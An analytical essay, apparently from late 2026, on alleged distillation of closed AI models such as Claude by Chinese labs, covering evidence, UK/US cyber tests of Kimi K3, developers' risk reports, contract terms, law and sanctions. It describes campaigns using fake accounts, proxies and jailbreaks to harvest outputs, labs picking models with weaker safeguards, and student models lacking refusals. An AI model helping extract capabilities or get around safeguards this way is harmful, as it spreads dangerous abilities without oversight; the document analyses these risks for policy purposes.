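A language model answers a question about its name by predicting likely text. Since late 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, and in some of them the assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude. A model pretrained on those pages will give these names some probability after "I am", and may keep using them until its developer trains it to use another name. A model trained on pages like those in DeepSeek's pretraining data could therefore call itself ChatGPT even if its developer had never sent OpenAI a request.

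In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert instead attributes the habit to fine-tuning on a closed model's outputs, in which the same clusters of words recur. He thinks the habit would be unlikely without reasoning text taken directly from the closed model, which would make a high rate meaningful evidence.

Comparing the base model with the finished one would help decide between the two explanations. If the base model already called itself Claude about as often, text from the web would be enough to explain it. If the rate rose sharply during fine-tuning, Claude's outputs were probably in the fine-tuning data, though the developer might have bought them or found them in a public collection. If Anthropic's allegations about forwarded requests are true, someone who questions "Kimi" through Moonshot's own service might occasionally be talking to Claude, so a fair test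 has to use downloaded weights.

### How much data is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic's February post gives exchanges and not tokens. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total is

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

DeepSeek pretrained V3, the basis for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 32 billion tokens is about 0.2% of that, which is too little to build a leading model from alone.

For fine-tuning, though, 16 million exchanges is a very large number. It is 20 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students, but only about seven times as many tokens, because R1's traces were long. Lambert estimates that fine-tuning sets using such data contain around a million prompts. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were 150 times the number of examples the s1 team used.

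The number of useful examples was probably much lower than the number of exchanges. When an agent works on software, each step can be a separate exchange. If a typical session took 40 steps, 16 million exchanges would amount to 400,000 tasks, half the number of examples in DeepSeek's set. A distiller would also discard some replies and use others only as grades. However, the September counts would come to about 380 billion tokens at the same assumed length, or 2.6% of V3's pretraining data. A company with that much material could use it long before the final stage of training.

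The volumes are large enough to matter, but they don't measure how much the student models gained. A US official told Reuters (via AsiaOne) that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing gives the official's view only limited support. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The advisory dates the campaigns from "at least late 2024", but much of the narrowing happened before the end of that year or in the few months after. Distillation may have started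 earlier than the agencies know, and the index values are approximate. SCSP cautions that such data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to closed models would be a temporary setback for some of these labs. Independent start-ups would be hit hardest, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

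### Was Kimi K3 trained on Claude Fable 5?

Kimi K3 is the most important single case because it involves a specific allegation, an open release and government tests. Moonshot launched it in mid-July 2026 and claimed it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Within a week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5. The September advisory repeated the accusation and called the amount of Fable data "significant".

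China rejected the US accusation against Moonshot AI and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, describes AI experts who called the charge "political" and "reckless" and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the charge by writing that, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

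That reply is incomplete. Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June, 37 days before K3 by ignacyr's count, then disabled it after the US government imposed restrictions on 12 June. Fable was therefore available for about 18 days in all before K3's launch. That is far too short for pretraining, but distillation mostly happens in fine-tuning, near the end of training. Moonshot's alleged 23 million exchanges over three months average about 250,000 a day. At that rate, a fifth of its traffic over 18 days would have supplied 900,000 exchanges, more than the number of examples used to train the models distilled from R1. The schedule would have been tight but not impossible, with little time for training and testing after the last data came in.

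Anthropic's own September report provides little support for the allegation. It states that only one distillation case involved models of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. The report covers only a sample of what Anthropic found, and the agencies may have evidence from other sources. The public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude is fairly strong, but the evidence that K3 learned much from Fable 5 is weak.

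### The government tests of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly after its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The top level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes compared K3 with leading American models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The more precise ExploitBench percentages come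 from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could by itself attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier than most real ones because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

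K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on. The table therefore compares capabilities and overstates how much more a criminal could get from the American models. A weaker model with no effective barrier may well be more useful to someone whose requests the provider's classifiers would block.

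### Why the tests can't identify the cause

Even if Moonshot did train K3 on millions of Claude's answers, the tests couldn't show how much of K3's hacking ability came from them. Calculating the gap recovered requires the student's score before distillation, and no one outside Moonshot has a version of K3 trained without Claude's outputs. K3 could also have learned from public code and vulnerability reports, or from reinforcement learning on Moonshot's own tasks. Kratsios himself offered a rival explanation when he alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. The teacher's score is uncertain too, because a distiller would have collected answers with the safeguards on, so Moonshot could only partly have reached the abilities that the 76.2% measures.

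The Decoder argues that because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, a training set built from Claude's answers would contain very little on the subject. On this argument, a model trained on that set might match leading models on ordinary benchmarks but do badly at exploits, as K3 did.

The same pattern would appear, however, if Moonshot had never used Claude and had put less effort into its models' hacking ability than its American rivals did. CAISI's comparison over time shows Chinese models trailing American ones in this area since early 2025. The argument also assumes that blocking dangerous answers stops the student model from learning the related ability, and the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggests that this is only partly true. Anthropic reports that distilled models in its own research could also help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even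 when the collected exchanges had little to do with those subjects, but it gives no figures.

Zhipu's experience is better evidence that safeguards affect what a distiller can collect. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills by having American models solve security challenges. It started with Fable 5 but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to another American developer's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

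The missing safeguards also have several possible causes. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, that may have weakened K3's refusals, but Moonshot also chose how much safety training to add afterwards. DeepSeek's R1 also answered many harmful prompts, although little evidence suggests that its reasoning was distilled from a closed model. The institutes did not compare K3's refusal rate with that of a similar model that wasn't distilled from a closed one.

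To separate these causes, a developer could train one copy of a base model on a closed model's answers and another on an equal amount of data from elsewhere, give both the same safety training, and compare their hacking scores and refusal rates. Researchers can do this with small open models, but only Moonshot has the earlier versions and training data needed to do it for K3.

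## What do closed developers' published safety arguments say about distillation?

Several closed developers publish a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to offer, along with reports applying it to particular models. Few of these documents are safety cases in the strict sense, but they serve the same purpose. Their wording determines which ways a model could lead to harm the developer has to consider.

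### Two routes in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its central table pairs dangerous capabilities with the argument a developer should be able to make once its models have them. The first row covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A product surface is a way to reach the model through the company, such as an app or an API. The quoted phrase also appears in the rows on novel weapons and automated research, where the developer should consider stronger attackers.

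Someone who runs a student of Claude on their own computer doesn't fit either half of that phrase neatly. Nobody has stolen Claude's weights. The company that trained the student did use a product surface, but "their" usage in the policy means usage by the people who might cause the harm, and a person who asks the student for help with a weapon may never have had a Claude account.

The measures that Anthropic expects the argument to need give little support for tracing the harm back to the distiller's use of the API, though a generous reader could do so. For known weapons, the measures are limits on the model's behaviour that are hard to jailbreak, quick detection of people who break the usage policy, and precautions against opportunistic theft. The rows on novel weapons and automated research add the phrase "unauthorized access to or modification of models". That could cover a network of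 fake accounts, but Anthropic's examples are stolen and modified weights.

Anthropic's policy mentions distillation only in its changelog. Until October 2024, the company's baseline security standard, called ASL-2, included a commitment to protect models against distillation attacks. Anthropic dropped it because models at that level had not reached potentially harmful capabilities, and added that distillation was still a concern for more capable models. This was fairly sensible, since a model without harmful capabilities has little harm to pass on through distillation, but the reason stops applying once models gain those capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The table in the current policy contains no commitment on distillation at any level.

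Another changelog entry, also from May 2025, explains why Anthropic excluded some insiders from its security standard. Anthropic was concerned about a biological threat in which large numbers of people get access to unguarded models, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request in a subject) was more likely than theft to cause this. The entry compares only jailbreaks and theft, but an open-weight student model with weak refusals would also give large numbers of people access to an unguarded, if less capable, model.

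### The eight routes in the February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first to apply the rewritten policy. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", using separate arguments for weaker and stronger models.

The safety argument for weaker models is that they lack dangerous capabilities. In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 2.8 times. It concluded that models like Sonnet 4 add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to an attacker. Although Anthropic doesn't mention distilled copies there, its conclusion covers them, because a model trained on Sonnet 4's outputs can't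 get more from Sonnet 4 than full access would give.

In the same trial, the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for the more capable Opus 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain whether its stronger models had crossed the policy's threshold, so it relied on safeguards for them.

Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Classifiers block such requests, and Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak so that it can fix it. Jailbreaks that keep getting fixed are of limited use to someone with a project lasting months. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten, and by February it knew of none in the previous six months.

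That last step doesn't carry over to a student model, which keeps working every day once someone has downloaded it.

Anthropic also considered seven variants of the threat besides public jailbreaks. An attacker might find a jailbreak alone, buy one, or exploit a customer whom Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. The attacker might steal the weights for private use, or someone else might steal them and make an unprotected version widely available. Anthropic redacted one variant. In the last, the attacker asks harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to help with a weapon.

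None of the published variants involves training another model, but two resemble distillation. In the sixth, as in open distillation, many people end up with access to an unprotected model. Anthropic thought this unlikely because its weights are hard to steal, and because a thief would have to distribute the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. A distiller faces neither obstacle, because it doesn't need Anthropic's weights and can release the student model openly.

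The eighth variant starts with harmless questions, as distillation often does. Anthropic considered this variant unlikely because its classifiers limit such tactics. That may be right when a person pieces the answers together, but Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment suggests it is only partly right when a model trains on them. The redacted variant may or may not concern distillation.

Anthropic concluded that it met its own standard. It stated this conclusion in the policy's words, which refer to product surfaces and stolen weights, so the conclusion covers only those two routes.

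The February ratings for novel weapons and automated research rested on a lack of capability, so they hold up better against distillation. This is slightly less clear-cut because Anthropic had removed some dangerous material from Opus 4.6's training data, and warned that a sophisticated attacker with the weights might restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. A distiller can similarly combine that knowledge with capabilities distilled from Opus 4.6 by starting from an open model whose developer removed nothing from its training data.

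### A caveat without an estimate

Anthropic's February report mentions distillation near the end, in a section on "acceleration dynamics", the ways Anthropic might raise global risk by helping other developers build powerful models sooner. The section lists distillation first, noting that it breaks the terms of service and that Anthropic works to prevent it. It then lists leaked secrets and the investment that commercial success attracts to the whole industry. Anthropic warns that the other developers' systems could pose risks similar to its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

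Anthropic calls these factors "meaningful caveats" to the low ratings elsewhere in the report and describes them as hard to quantify. It identifies the route and the missing safeguards but gives no argument that the risk is small. It leaves the ratings unchanged, and the executive summary presents them without the caveats.

In a public post the same month, Anthropic was much firmer, describing illicitly distilled models as creating "significant national security risks" and warning that releasing them openly multiplies the danger. A post written to persuade policymakers will sound more certain than a risk assessment, but the two documents are still hard to reconcile. If the danger is significant, one would expect it to affect a rating, or at least to receive its own rough estimate.

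Grouping distillation with acceleration in general also makes distillation's effect on risk look more ambiguous than it is. Anthropic says faster AI progress could reduce risk as well as increase it, and its first example of a benefit is that democracies might keep their lead over authoritarian states. That may be an argument for Anthropic building models quickly, but not for Chinese companies copying them, because Anthropic itself says that copying shrinks the lead.

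### How absolute and marginal risk leave the student out

The February report describes both the marginal and the absolute form of each risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The report defines absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Both arguments tend to leave out the risk from a student model trained on Claude's answers. The student is another developer's system, so when Anthropic calculates Claude's marginal risk, it subtracts the student's risk as part of the background. The more dangerous the student is, the smaller Claude's marginal risk looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other developers' models pose 2 units of risk, that a student of Claude raises the total to 5, and that Claude itself raises it to 6. Claude's marginal risk is then 6 − 5 = 1. But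 if nobody had ever been able to query Claude, the total would have been 2, so offering Claude added 4 units.

Absolute risk also leaves out the student model, because it describes a world where every developer has Anthropic's practices, including its safeguards. In that world, nobody releases an unprotected copy.

The Anthropic policy's definition of marginal risk analysis could correct the first problem. It defines this analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic could have prevented a student model, the risk from that model is not unavoidable and shouldn't count as background. It is hard to determine how much of this risk Anthropic could have prevented, and the policy doesn't mention students of Anthropic's own models in this context.

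The policy also limits how Anthropic may use such comparisons. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones might simply take the lead. It now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If that reasoning is a major factor in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A distilled competitor would appear in that comparison, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to say how much of the competitor's ability came from Claude.

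### What the August report added

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, treats distillation much more seriously. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model, by someone who gets around controls such as regional restrictions and breaks the usage policy. thezvi explains that the direct reason to prevent such attacks is that the student model might share the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. This makes distillation a safety matter, whereas the 2024 policy had classed it under security.

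rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report from a security perspective, describes two criteria for a successful attack. The attacker must obtain roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, and training on them must bring a real improvement on tests that Anthropic considers high-risk, which cover coding, hacking and biology. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its service, with and without measures that shorten or paraphrase Claude's visible reasoning. The measures clearly reduced the students' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. At the report's cut-off date, 15 July, the newest of these measures protected only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

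These experiments provide a way to measure what a student model gains in a dangerous field, which February's caveat lacked. But the criteria leave gaps. The s1 team's 1,000 traces, for example, are only a tenth of Anthropic's volume threshold. The definition also requires someone to get around controls. Suppose a start-up collected Claude's answers through its own honestly registered account and trained an open model on them. It would break the terms, but this would not count as a distillation attack under the definition, even though the open model would lack Claude's safeguards.

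As rud.is points out, hacking is one of the fields in which Anthropic tests students in the report, but it isn't one of the four threats that the policy requires Anthropic to rate. Hacking therefore has no overall rating that could change, even if Anthropic measured precisely how much hacking ability passes to a student.

Two incidents in the report show how much a safety argument depends on which route to misuse the developer has in mind. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate Claude's answers had about 133 million exchanges with it while the biological classifiers were off. Anthropic later reviewed the exchanges for signs of weapons work and found nothing concerning. It reasoned in part that serious help with a weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. That reasoning works well for a person asking questions, but it barely applies to someone collecting unfiltered answers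 to train a model. There is no sign that anyone did so.

In the second incident, contractors at data-labelling companies used a software flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was restricted at the time. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agreed that weapons work was unlikely, but said distillation was by far the bigger worry.

The classifier gap changed one of Anthropic's risk ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report corrected the February rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had left out a route. Anthropic has not made a similar correction for distillation, although it reported a large increase in the known volume of distillation between February and September.

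In the report, Anthropic also expects stealing a model's weights to become relatively more attractive as it closes other ways of extracting the model's abilities, including distillation. The ASL-3 protections do not cover state-backed attackers, so preventing distillation could shift some risk to weight theft by those attackers, which Anthropic doesn't claim to prevent.

### System cards

A system card describes one model and its tests at release. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly mentions distillation. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists "distillation attempts" with hacking, biology and chemistry as subjects on which Anthropic's safeguards visibly intervene.

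The same card introduced safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's justification, which refers back to the February section on acceleration. So a caveat that had changed no rating later helped justify a product restriction. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable's answers to such requests without telling the user, but gave up the secrecy within 48 hours, after strong criticism. The reversal did not affect the visible measures against distillation.

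Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, published on 1 September, has no section on distillation in its contents and doesn't mention it in its summary. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, which had still been uncertain in February. This makes the question of distillation more pressing, because the safety argument about known weapons can no longer rely on the model's inability to help and has to rely on safeguards.

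According to the card, Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can reach directly, have identical weights and differ only in their system-level safeguards. A student model distilled from their outputs doesn't inherit those safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic judges that the model falls short of replacing rare experts, so that part of the safety argument still rests on the model's inability.

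The table sets Anthropic's documents side by side:

| Document | Routes to harm covered | Is distillation named? | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy change, October 2024 | Theft and other attacks on models | Yes, to drop a commitment, with a reason | Security |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Jailbreaks, exempted users, harmless-looking questions, stolen weights | Yes, as a caveat with no estimate | Safety |
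| Fable 5 card, June 2026 | Misuse of the service | Yes, as a target of safeguards | Safety |
| Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Use of products, stolen weights | Only in the changelog | Security |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Misuse, stolen weights, distillation | Yes, with a definition and tests | Safety |
| Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 | Misuse of the service | Not in the summary or contents | – |

None of these documents treats distillation mainly as a commercial matter, although Anthropic obviously has a commercial interest in preventing it.

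### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers draw a similar boundary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires both security controls for a model and safeguards against malicious users once the model reaches a high level of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) separates "deployment mitigations", which counter misuse of the service, from "security mitigations", which protect the weights from theft. A model that another company trains on the service's answers fits neither category.

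OpenAI's framework also contains a marginal-risk clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause applies however the other developer built its system, so if that system were distilled from OpenAI's own model, the distillation could become a reason for OpenAI to protect its model less. The two conditions make a large reduction in protection unlikely, but they still allow some reduction.

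### What the law requires

Anthropic meets California's and the EU's legal requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary policy. A topic missing from the policy may still be covered in the framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also develop scenarios for how each harm could come about. A scenario in which someone distils the model would easily count, but developers choose which scenarios to develop. The code's security commitment covers unauthorised access and unauthorised release as well as theft. Using fake accounts is arguably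 unauthorised access, so the code may cover slightly more than Anthropic's phrase about product surfaces and stolen weights.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Distillation is foreseeable because Anthropic has already reported distillation campaigns. "Materially contribute" could cover indirect help, such as supplying another model's training data.

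The definition has a further condition, however. The harm must come from an incident involving "a frontier model", which means one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

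That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. On a literal reading, a closed developer doesn't have to count harm done by a student of that size, however much the student learned from the developer's model. A student above the threshold would itself be a frontier model, and the wording seems to allow that the teacher's developer could share responsibility for the risk.

New York's RAISE Act came closest to addressing distillation directly. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if it was made by "knowledge distillation" from another frontier model and the computing cost more than $5 million. That would have covered some student models well below California's threshold, though not one as cheap as s1. But the duties applied to large developers for the models they trained themselves, so the bill regulated the student's developer and placed no new duties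 on the teacher's. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which has no clause on distillation.

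## How much protection do the terms of service give?

The contract a customer accepted when opening an account is the main prohibition on distilling a closed model. The business contracts are OpenAI's Services Agreement (the version dated May 2025), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still refer to the Services Agreement and add no distillation clause of their own.

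### What the three contracts forbid

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products | Accessing the service to build a competing product or train competing models | Using the service to develop models that compete with it |
| Related bans | Model extraction, trading API keys, bypassing safeguards | Reverse engineering, reselling access, helping others break the ban | Extracting or replicating the models, bypassing safety features |
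| Exceptions | Classifiers and similar models kept in-house; OpenAI's own fine-tuning service | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | None stated |
| Who owns the outputs | The customer | The customer | Google claims no ownership |

A customer can therefore own an answer and still have promised not to train a rival model on it. Google is stricter about Gemini answers based on Google Search results, which customers may not use to train any model, competing or not.

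OpenAI's terms restrict what customers do with outputs, while Anthropic's and Google's restrict what customers do with the service. Suppose a company uses Claude for customer support, keeps the logs, and a year later decides to train a chatbot on them. On a literal reading of Anthropic's terms, the company never accessed Claude to build a competitor. Anthropic clearly intends a wider ban, because its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* rules out any use of outputs to train competing models. An arbitrator would have to decide which reading prevails.

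The help page is also hard to follow because it allows customers to train summarisation and sentiment-analysis tools but forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models", the usual way to train a summariser.

Anthropic gives safety as one reason for the ban, warning on its help page that models trained on Claude's outputs won't have Anthropic's safety measures and that it can't see how people use them. But the ban depends mostly on whether the student model competes with Claude, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A general chatbot with excellent safeguards would break the ban. A specialised chemistry model might not compete with anything the provider sells, yet Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on harmless chemistry answers can make a model better at harmful chemistry. Providers separately forbid harmful uses of their services, but a company that trained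 such a model for honest purposes might not break that rule either.

### What a provider could sue for

A claim for breach of contract is the most direct remedy, but it may not be worth much to Anthropic. Its terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A distiller that had paid $2 million for Claude's answers in that time would normally owe at most another $2 million, doubling what it spent on the training data. OpenAI, by contrast, can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its restrictions, and its 12-month cap on damages doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which would probably include using a network of fake accounts.

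Anthropic's liability limit has one exception relevant to safety. A customer who breaks the ban must cover, without limit, claims that other people bring against Anthropic as a result. If victims of a student model sued Anthropic, it could try to recover the money from the distiller, but that would only protect Anthropic's finances, not prevent the harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration, after 45 days of informal talks at Anthropic and 60 at OpenAI. By comparison, the s1 team fine-tuned its student model in 26 minutes. Either company can go to court sooner for an order to stop the conduct, but it first has to find out what is happening and who is responsible.

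Copyright gives closed developers little help against distillation. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image made by an AI system. It therefore probably does not protect a model's unedited answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in those answers to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer obeys its terms, so if any such rights exist, it could argue that a distiller never received them.

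Trade-secret law fits some of the alleged conduct better. US federal law allows people to study a product to learn how it works, but not to obtain a secret through misrepresentation, which includes opening accounts under false names. The provider would still have to identify the secret. Reasoning traces that it deliberately hides are a much better candidate than answers that it sells to anyone with an account, which are hardly secret. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's alleged recovery of Claude's stored traces may therefore be the strongest basis for a claim. A broader theory treats the abilities that a distiller extracts through millions of ordinary answers as a trade secret. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, favour sanctions based on that theory but acknowledge that it would be a novel interpretation of the law.

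The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to obtain information don't break this law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who registers honestly but distils a model in breach of the provider's terms seems to be in the same position. A company that opens new accounts after the provider has banned it, or hides its location to get around a regional block, has a weaker defence because the provider had refused it access altogether.

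All these claims are harder to enforce against a company in China. Chinese courts can enforce foreign arbitration awards under an international treaty, but an award binds the party that agreed to the contract. In the campaigns Anthropic described, that party was often a proxy service or a shell company. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the proxy services, since some may be within reach of American courts and their business depends on low legal risk. In March 2026 they described enforcement as "detection without meaningful consequences". The sanction Anthropic has reported using is to ban accounts, and Alibaba allegedly lost one pool of accounts and soon moved to another.

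### People who only download the student

Someone who downloads a finished student model or a public collection of the teacher's answers usually has no agreement with the teacher's provider. Hartford, who made the uncensored WizardLM, argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that customers can publish their outputs under a permissive licence because OpenAI gives them ownership of those outputs, and that OpenAI's restrictions don't bind people who later use the data.

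That is a developer's reading rather than a court's, and it doesn't excuse a customer who collects answers on someone else's behalf. Anthropic explicitly bans helping a third party to train a competing model. A developer could also bring a trade-secret claim against a later user who knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained the secret improperly. But once a model is published, it is usually hard to argue that its contents are still secret. None of the four kinds of claim is much of a threat to an ordinary person running a downloaded model at home.

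A person harmed by the student model can't enforce the ban either. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to outsiders, so only OpenAI can sue the customer for breaking the ban, even if obeying it would have prevented the harm.

### US government measures

A government can impose penalties that a private company can't. On 23 April 2026 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it describes foreign campaigns that used proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. ASIS International reports that Kratsios wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Companies can strip learned refusals, but not the provider's classifiers and account checks,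 because the student model never had them.

Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences, but he promised only to explore options for penalties. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US policy institute IAPS, called for more specific ways to hold distillers accountable.

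The main bill in the House of Representatives is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April according to The Next Web. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the bill, the government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted abilities from American models, along with the networks that supplied their fake accounts, and would publish a list of attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to put those companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. The president could also choose to freeze their property.

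Just Security defends that discretion because a company has more reason to stop if doing so might spare it the penalty. It also considers the investigation useful in itself, because the public evidence doesn't yet show how much any particular Chinese developer depends on distillation.

The bill apparently hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the government to pass it and to put the accused companies on the Entity List (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have announced their own bill. In October, a bipartisan group of lawmakers made a third, more modest proposal, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance could help providers, but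 it wouldn't penalise anyone.

In June, President Trump separately signed a national security memorandum that included protecting American models from Chinese distillation. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes the memorandum as mainly an order to speed up military use of AI.

The administration doesn't need a new law to impose sanctions. The Commerce Department can already add a company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act also provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from serious trade-secret theft, and on those who significantly support it. Wildeford and Bearman think the act could cover the proxy services. The government first used it in February 2026, but applying it to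 distillation would depend on the untested trade-secret theory.

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Hansen's appeal in November suggests that the government had still not sanctioned the accused companies, or at least most of them.

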